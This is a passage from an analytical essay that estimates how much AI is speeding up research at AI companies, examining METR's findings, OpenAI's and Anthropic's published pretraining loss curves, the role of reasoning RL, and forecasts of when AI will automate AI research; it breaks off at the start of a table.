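The overall speedup depends little on how easily extra code makes up for a shortage of other work, because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they move to other work and spend only 17 percent of their time coding. To produce 8 times as much code, they must then be coding 23 times faster, and the overall speedup is 2.75 times. If code is a very good substitute, they spend 95 percent of their time coding and need to code only 4.2 times faster, and the overall speedup is 3.1 times.

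AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa settles on about 2.5. The estimate would be higher if AI also sped up other parts of research. Making those parts 1.3 times faster, for example, would raise the original 2.8 to 3.2.

The calculation's measure of code is less reliable. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Correcting for this would leave a 4.4-fold increase in code and a speedup of about 2. Researchers also use AI to produce things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing a project's dependencies. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suspects that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it is nearly worthless. If so, researchers produce about 2.7 times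 as much useful code, and the simple formula gives a speedup of only 1.6.

I find a figure of around 2 for the second quarter more believable than 4, at least for the effect of coding alone. But the amount of code was still rising quickly then, so we can't infer much about October from that figure.

### Testing the tenfold estimate

Cotra works backward from METR's doubling of progress to a research speedup of 4 to 9 times at the start and perhaps 10 by now. A tenfold speedup here means every researcher does ten days' worth of thinking, reading and typing each day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since people on large teams get in each other's way.

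Using Greenblatt's formula, Kwa estimates that doubling the pace of research and development requires a speedup of 3.5, much lower than Cotra's estimate. Most of the difference arises because Kwa's figure is for doubling software progress, while Cotra's is for doubling overall progress, which also depends on training compute. If software has to improve 3 times as fast to double overall progress, Greenblatt's formula gives a required speedup of 7.4, not far below the 9 at the top of Cotra's range.

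The step from there to 10 allows for improvements getting harder to find. It is harder to defend, because it depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose that labour has to triple every year just to keep software improving at its old rate, as in the invented company above. If software improves *m* times as fast for *t* years, AI has to supply a speedup of

$$m^2 \times 3^{(m-1)t}$$

| Software progress, compared with the old pace | Speedup needed at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
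|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 6 | 14 | 32 |
| 3 times | 9 | 27 | 81 |

A tenfold speedup is consistent with software having improved twice as fast for ten months, or 2.5 times as fast for three and a half months. If the acceleration began in October 2025 and software had to improve 3 times as fast, a tenfold speedup is far too small.

More compute for experiments has the opposite effect. In this model, doubling it relative to its earlier growth trend halves every number in the table. Tadepalli's objection therefore matters more to Cotra's estimate than the choice between Greenblatt's weights and equal weights.

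Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12. A 12-fold speedup would make software progress about 3.5 times faster and overall progress about 2.2 times faster, before allowing for harder problems. METR's estimate is close to that, but any speedup from 4-fold to 30-fold would be compatible with a doubling, so the match is weak confirmation. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. I think she is right that the research speedup must be several times larger than the progress speedup, and that nobody can yet say whether it is 5-fold or 15-fold.

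### A single jump or a faster trend

Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger class of Anthropic models, scored far above the models before it. Anthropic may have made a large one-time gain by training a bigger model, then continued at its old pace. That would raise the average pace over the year without changing the underlying trend.

Suppose AECI normally rises 15 points a year, and one large model adds a one-time gain of 7 points. AECI then rises 22 points that year, about 1.5 times the normal gain, and 15 points the next. A doubling of the annual rate would instead add 30 points each year. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the models that came after the jump.

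Mowshowitz argues that a single jump could explain the results from the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule this out because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview. Including the unreleased models also raised the AECI estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay refitted METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope. The data matched this version quite well, with a slope after the jump about 1.6 times the earlier one. In another version, which assumes that a new model takes ten weeks to affect research, the slope was 1.7 times as steep. dprkay suspects that the pace for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5 times the old one and has only recently reached 2. That would be a smaller acceleration so far but a more worrying direction.

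The refits use a handful of models with wide error bars, and dprkay had to guess which class the unnamed ones belong to. A company can also train a larger model without faster growth in compute if its earlier models were smaller than its compute allowed, so METR's finding about compute doesn't rule out a jump.

Fitting to benchmarks is another possible explanation. Companies train on tasks that resemble the tests, and people write new tests in response to what models can do, so an index might follow a straight line partly because of how it is built. But this would create a false acceleration only if Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks more heavily after October 2025 than before. I take this possibility seriously because of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, but METR also considered evidence other than benchmarks. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could produce the same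 pattern, and METR lists this as one way it might be wrong.

### AI acceleration or continuing RL gains

AI progress sped up before AI could have helped researchers much. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress 2 to 3 times as fast as that of other models. In an Alignment Forum comment, Popst argues that this acceleration began at least 18 months before coding tools made researchers faster. Popst attributes it to companies scaling up expensive methods from a very low base, which would make the fast pace temporary.

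Popst's argument explains the 2024 acceleration well but the newer one less well. METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, so it already includes Anthropic's first reasoning models. The introduction of reasoning RL therefore can't explain why progress sped up again afterwards, although a faster expansion of RL could.

Such an expansion might not show up in total training compute. If RL went from 5 to 50 percent of the total in a year while the total grew at its usual fourfold rate, RL compute would have grown 40-fold. METR could check this because it saw compute figures for each domain, but the public can't. dprkay suggests that by late 2026, RL's share may have been too high to double again. If so, RL compute could no longer outgrow the total, which fits METR's view that AI's part in the acceleration has increased over time. But RL can also improve without more compute, through better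 training tasks or a stronger base model such as the one behind Mythos.

The two causes also overlap. When agents write thousands of new training tasks and a model improves by practising on them, AI has accelerated research and RL has produced the gain. Assigning each cause a percentage of that gain makes little sense, because the effect of each depends on the other.

The overlap matters for whether AI research is automated before the gains from RL flatten. If AI improves models mainly by improving RL, progress would slow when those gains flatten, even at a company whose researchers had become ten times faster. If AI also finds better architectures, data and pretraining methods, progress would slow much less. METR's public evidence can't distinguish these cases, because AECI measures finished models after all their training.

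Anthropic could measure how much of the gain comes from new RL methods by applying each one to an old base model and an old set of tasks, with the same compute. It could also track how much its pretraining has improved before any RL begins, as OpenAI did later in November when it published its loss curves.

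## What pretraining records add

Pretraining loss helps distinguish gains from pretraining and gains from RL, but companies usually keep it secret. OpenAI published its record on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved for almost three years, then began to improve quickly in 2026. Progress may therefore depend less on RL than it did in 2025, but a slowdown in RL has become harder to see.

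### How OpenAI measures pretraining

OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity, which is another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives "chocolate" some probability of coming next. The loss is the average over all *N* tokens of a test text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

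Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave that token a probability of about 41 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

The test works only if the model has never seen the text, so OpenAI uses code from its private codebase. A member of the GPT-4.5 team, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, called this the company's best test of this kind. Letting a model reason first doesn't lower its loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

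OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only put that intelligence to use. Pachocki published the figures partly to propose that companies use them to set shared limits on development.

### Three flat years and a steep fall

The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then hardly changed. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, at 0.876. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 the loss had reached 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

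*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the record, fits two straight lines to the 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken more than six years to get from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

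### What RL added while the loss stood still

During the flat years, OpenAI's models improved enormously, mostly because of what happened after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the article that contains Anthropic's loss curve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the losses beside each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

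| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. So better pretraining can't explain much of that gap, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of it to RL. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than either model but no reasoning RL, and it scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

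However, the 22-point gap does not isolate the effect of RL. Epoch AI notes that companies began using more RL, more inference compute and long chains of thought within the same few months. If o3 had to answer as briefly as GPT-4o, the gap would probably be much smaller. The gap also depends on the index, and is 17 to 18 points in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The larger increase came with 3.7, the first of the three that could reason at length.

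Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much factors other than pretraining contributed to progress across many models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. So about half the progress of these models came from outside pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

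### Could the break be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o and may not have corrected its figures for the change. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's tokens. OpenAI would have made progress in 2024 that doesn't appear on the graph, and the bend in 2026 would be less sharp. But the later fall would still be several times as steep as the earlier one.

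Using code as the test text could have the opposite effect. If a company adds more code to its training data, its models will predict code better even if they learn nothing more about other subjects. Every leading company had strong commercial reasons to add code in 2025 and 2026. Ivanov's result was about the same for code, web pages and other test text, which is some reassurance, though only for open models.

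Kaplan also lists training changes that can raise the loss without making the model worse after RL, such as reducing the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) on a different schedule near the end of training. If OpenAI changed such settings between models, some of the movement in the graph is unrelated to ability.

Anthropic's curve is the best available check, because another company measured it on different data. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn of 2026. It fell by about 0.018 a year in the first period and roughly 0.025 a year in the second, which is at most about 1.5 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found in an update to its analysis that Anthropic's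 loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

Ending the curve with Anthropic's best unreleased model, which had a loss of 0.225 in November, makes the final stretch too steep and so overstates the company's acceleration. The second rate becomes 0.031 a year, but only because a model still inside the company is compared with older ones dated by their release. An internal model from August already had a loss of 0.238, almost as low as that of Fable 5.2, which came out later.

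OpenAI's improvement in 2026 is probably real, since a fall of 0.14 is unlikely to happen by chance. The factor of seven is much less reliable because it depends on how flat the trend really was in earlier years.

### How pretraining can hide a slowdown in RL

The capabilities of OpenAI's models did not improve faster, although that might be expected if its pretraining improved so much faster. In a December 5 note, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR point out that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index changes slope when the loss curve does.

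METR's researchers suggest that a model's score depends on both how well it predicts a single token and how well it uses many tokens to work through a problem. Pretraining loss measures only the first, while the tests behind both indexes let a model write as much as it needs. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on each ability. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

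The OpenAI scores above fit it well. From o1 to o3, AECI rose 6.5 points in four months, or about 1.6 points a month, while loss barely changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose 27.4 points in 19 months, or about 1.4 points a month, while loss fell by 0.141. If better pretraining helped at all during the second period, everything else must have added less per month than before.

How much less depends on how much a lower loss raises the score. The table uses METR's two rates for the fall in loss and an assumed rise in OpenAI's score of 17 points a year, both before and after February 2026.

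| Value of a 0.01 fall in loss | From pretraining, before and after | From RL and everything else, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.4 and 3.1 | 16.6 and 13.9 |
| 0.5 points | 1.1 and 7.8 | 15.9 and 9.2 |
| 1.0 points | 2.2 and 15.6 | 14.8 and 1.4 |

The yearly gain from RL and everything else drops by more than 40 percent in the middle row and almost disappears in the bottom row. The total yearly gain is the same in all three rows, so the capability index would follow a straight line in each case. Gains from RL could therefore flatten while overall AI progress continues at the same rate, which makes steady scores in 2026 weaker evidence against flattening than they seem.

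Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, which would mean 3.6 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. At that rate, OpenAI's pretraining alone would have added 56 points per year after the break, but the actual gains were far smaller. Either much of GPT-4.5's lead came from better post-training, or the same reduction in loss has added far fewer points since. The two columns also aren't fully separate. In the chess and mathematics experiments, models with better pretraining gained more from the same RL, so part of pretraining's contribution appears only after RL.

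A better way to look for flattening is to compare models with nearly equal losses, and Anthropic's data allow this:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
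| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Between the two Sonnet models, the score rose about 1.3 points a month with no change in loss. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, it rose about 2.3 points a month. Fable 5.2 came out soon after the internal August model and scored 3.6 points higher with almost the same loss. In these few comparisons, Anthropic's gains from sources other than pretraining were at least about as fast in 2026 as in the early days of reasoning RL. This is evidence against the gains from RL having already flattened at Anthropic. However, longer thinking or other post-training may have contributed some of the points, and an error of a point or two would change the monthly rates a lot.

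### Postponed work or help from AI

Extra compute alone probably can't explain the steep fall at OpenAI. Under the usual scaling law for pretraining,

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is training compute, *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach, and *a* and *α* are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by less than the one before. If compute grows at a steady rate, the fall should slow down, as Cotra and Denain observe.

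A member of the GPT-4.5 team said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for about 100 times more compute, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be roughly tenfold. That step lowered the loss by about 0.034. To reach GPT-6.2 Astra's loss at the same rate, OpenAI would have needed 3.4 more tenfold increases, or about 2,400 times GPT-4.5's compute. At the usual fourfold a year, compute would have grown only about 11-fold between the two models. GPT-4's loss is a rounded figure and the tokenizer may distort it, but the shortfall is large enough to suggest that better methods or data produced much of the improvement.

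Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, often far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Compute still matters a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

Data may matter more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's best public training recipe and best public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Agents can help filter data and write new text, so AI could plausibly have sped up pretraining this way. But the experiments used at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and ended before OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply.

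A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had postponed its pretraining work and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this should be the default assumption and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than it had used for earlier pretraining runs. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then trained several larger models in quick succession.

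The timing favours gw. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI must have settled most of Spud's design by late 2025. AI agents were much weaker then, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration at that time, even at Anthropic. AI help is very unlikely to have been the main reason the fall began, but it could have contributed much more to the models that came five or six months later.

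The difference between the two companies is also consistent with OpenAI catching up on postponed work. If AI help were the main cause, the trend in Anthropic's loss should have bent about as sharply as OpenAI's, since Anthropic was using AI heavily in its research. METR suggests that part of the difference is because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. Anthropic would therefore have had less postponed work to catch up on.

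The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, one that also doesn't depend on help from AI. In a recent comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in slope in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, and the second may have happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning RL later. RL can't explain all of the second acceleration, because Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell somewhat faster after early 2025, and RL doesn't lower pretraining loss. But that change was modest, so RL could still account for much of the acceleration.

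Pachocki's forecast suggests that AI's largest effect on pretraining is still to come. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, as they recently did in mathematics. He also expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. Under gw's explanation, the fall should slow as OpenAI works through its backlog of postponed work, unless AI is by then supplying new ideas as fast as OpenAI uses up the old ones.

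## What forecasters say comes first

Most forecasters give a date for either automated AI research or the end of the fast gains from reasoning RL, but not both, so readers usually have to work out the order themselves.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group then expected later dates for a time, but in its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) return to 2027. Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, gives a later date. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Benjamin Todd weighed the evidence in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of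 an AI acceleration?* and left the question open.

| Forecaster | Date | When RL gains slow | When AI automates research | Order implied (all inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | No date | During 2027 (stated) | Automation first, if RL gains last into 2027 |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Possible, no date (stated) | 45 percent chance by the start of 2033 (stated) | Unclear |
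| Ord | 2025 | After one or two more tenfold increases in RL compute (stated) | No date | Probably slowing first |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | From about 2026 (stated) | SAR in 2031 (stated) | Slowing first |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | 2026 or 2027 (stated) | About 2029 (inferred from its three-year median for general AI) | Slowing first |
| Ge and colleagues | February 2026 | After June 2026 (stated) | No date | Probably slowing first |
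| Kwa, for METR | February 2026 | Not in the model | 99 percent automated in 2032 (stated) | Slowing first, unless RL gains last six years |
| Todd | Spring 2026 | No date | In 3–4 years on trend, 1–2 if progress accelerates (stated) | Unclear |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | No date | SAR in 2027 (stated) | Automation first, if RL gains last through 2027 |

Forecasters who expect slowing first mean different things by it. Kokotajlo and *METR Time Horizons* refer to compute convergence, which has probably already happened. Ord means that each tenfold increase in RL compute yields too little improvement, and Ge and colleagues mean that reasoning ability itself levels off, whatever the cause.

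### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's current model, published in December 2025, tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. The model has three stages.

The first stage forecasts when an automated coder will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the task length that the forecasters think such a coder would have to handle. The trend slows if chips and staff grow more slowly, and speeds up as AI helps with research. It can also speed up if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

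The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which also has research taste. Automated coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, but the supply of chips limits how many it can run, so further progress increasingly depends on learning more from each one. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, or if its taste improves quickly as effective compute grows.

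In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the question is whether better research taste can keep accelerating progress without more chips or faster coding. With Lifland's median settings in December, it could not, because each doubling of the research speedup took 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of the simulations, successive doublings took less and less time.

The model counts past gains from reasoning RL as part of the time-horizon trend and future gains as part of general software progress, with no separate input for them at any stage. It also assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, so a shortage of RL tasks can't slow progress in the model. Lifland made his own forecast later than the model's, partly because of possible data bottlenecks.

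The model does not include RL, but Kokotajlo discussed it when the model came out. He thought the faster trend since 2024 probably came from companies scaling up RL, and that the pace should fall back towards the long-run average once RL took up most of training compute. He also reported the model's forecasts if time horizons grow at a steady exponential rate. The automated coder then arrives in 2034 at his usual estimate of that rate and in 2030 at the RL era's four-month doubling time, so the forecast moves by about four years depending on whether the RL-era pace lasts.

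### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

*AI 2027* describes a faster timeline than its team's median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028 by publication, although he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The essay suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

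Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone about 65 percent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, against a forecast of 85 percent, though OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than within 2027. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to 75 percent.

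The scenario also overestimated AI's boost to research, the quantity that matters most for automation. By the forecasters' own estimate, cited in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the boost was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. The shortfall is partly due to their having since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
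|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in 2030 | Automated coder in mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 | Automated coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

In 2025, the forecasts moved to later dates, mostly because AI sped up research less in the new model before coding was fully automated. In April 2026, they moved to earlier dates because of new data on time horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, lowering that requirement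 alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

By August the group had become uneasy about relying on time horizons at all, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the automated coder, based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, which gives

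$$t = 5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

or May 2028. The full model gives a somewhat earlier date because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more tasks.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But the methods aren't fully independent. Time horizons, revenue and uplift all grew quickly in the same two years, and if RL drove much of that growth, a flattening of its gains would make all three forecasts too early. The forecasters' ranges allow for considerable error. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90 percent chance by April 2030, while Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070.

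### Why the date moved to 2027

Less than three months later, Lifland's median for a more demanding milestone was over two years earlier than his August median for the automated coder. The main reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, which is consistent with treating the 80 percent as a share of the speedup's logarithm (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74). Progress in *AI 2027* reaches that speedup five months later than Anthropic did. The scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up research had looked far too high, but now apparently looked too low.

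The group now thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. Several methods support the first date:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
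| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that reach a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method is the most fragile. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November, so the filter discards nearly all the simulated runs and keeps the most extreme. If the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the method gives a later date, because that implies slower growth than in most of the remaining runs.

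To raise the probability of the speedup from 4 to 50 percent, the evidence in the METR report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speedup is real as if it isn't. It is probably weaker than that, because METR said an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one would not have surprised it. But the 4 percent came from a model the forecasters now think was wrong, and a better model might have given the speedup a much higher probability from the start. The forecasters looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

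In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people have revised their forecasts too far. One reason is that Anthropic has probably added compute for experiments, and doubling that compute relative to its trend would raise overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also finds the claimed speedups from AI implausible, because if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, to losing its best models.

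OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40 percent of headcount or 30 percent of the team's compute to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. The survey doesn't count any help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full effect must be larger, as Tadepalli also expects. Google DeepMind also fits the 2027 forecast awkwardly, because its newest public models have nearly caught up even though its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's.

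Other forecasters moved in the same direction by different amounts. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

Which comes first depends less on why Anthropic's pace has increased than on whether the faster pace lasts. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste requires the recent pace to continue for another eight to ten months, but not to increase further. If much of that pace comes from RL, the forecast of 2027 implicitly assumes that RL's gains will hold up until then.

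### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa built his model because he found the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, too complicated and too sensitive to one of them. That parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa found that changing it alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

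A small example shows why. Suppose an automated coder is ten doublings away and the first takes four months.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10 percent shorter | 26 months |
| The same | 40 months |
| 10 percent longer | 64 months |

These cases are hard to tell apart in the first few doublings. Three doublings take 10.8, 12 and 13.2 months, and errors in METR's estimates could easily hide those differences. The switch to uplift in August was partly a response to this problem, because a forecast based on uplift depends much less on how the trend curves.

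Kwa's own model has eight parameters and no time horizons. Its main equation describes how quickly software efficiency *S* improves:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much attention, as in Amdahl's law. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and compute matter, and a larger *β* means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. A second equation turns effective compute into automation:

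$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{E_{50}}{C S}\right)^{v}}$$

*E*<sub>50</sub> is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. To keep the forecast cautious, Kwa assumed that automation never reaches 100 percent, but the median simulation passes 99 percent in 2032.

The date when AI could do nearly all the work depends heavily on *v*. Kwa assumes that at the start of 2026 AI could do 25 to 50 percent of the work, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant and AI could do 40 percent of the work at the start, it would reach 99 percent at the end of 2028 with Kwa's fastest value of *v*, in late 2031 with a middle value and in early 2034 with the slowest.

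This model also has no separate term for RL, but if gains from RL flattened, the fivefold growth in software efficiency would slow. If that growth had fallen to threefold in January 2026, the middle case would move from late 2031 to the spring of 2033. Losing RL would delay automation by only about a year and a half because compute would keep growing and other research would continue. Kwa thinks progress would stall for longer only if growth in chips and staff slowed around 2030 and companies also found nothing new to scale up. Companies have already scaled up pretraining, RL and longer thinking in turn, and Kwa thinks finding one or two more things to scale up could be enough to keep progress going.

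Observations from 2026 offer a first test. With the middle value of *v*, the simplified version gives a research speedup of about 2.4x in November 2026. The fastest value gives 3.8x, or 5.2x if AI could already do half the work in January. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5x, based on Anthropic's code output in the second quarter, is close to the middle case. Cotra's figure of 10x for the autumn is far above all of these, and if it is right, the 2032 date is much too late.

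### How the forecasts of a slowdown have fared

*METR Time Horizons* made the clearest prediction for 2026. It predicted that time horizons would go from doubling every 3.5 months back to the older trend of doubling every seven months, and one of its charts shows the change complete by the end of the year. Greenblatt had expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for two years from August 2025. METR's November estimate of about 40 working hours for GPT-6 Astra can be used to roughly check these predictions, but it comes from a new set of tasks.

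| Starting point | 7-month doublings | 170-day doublings | 3.5-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
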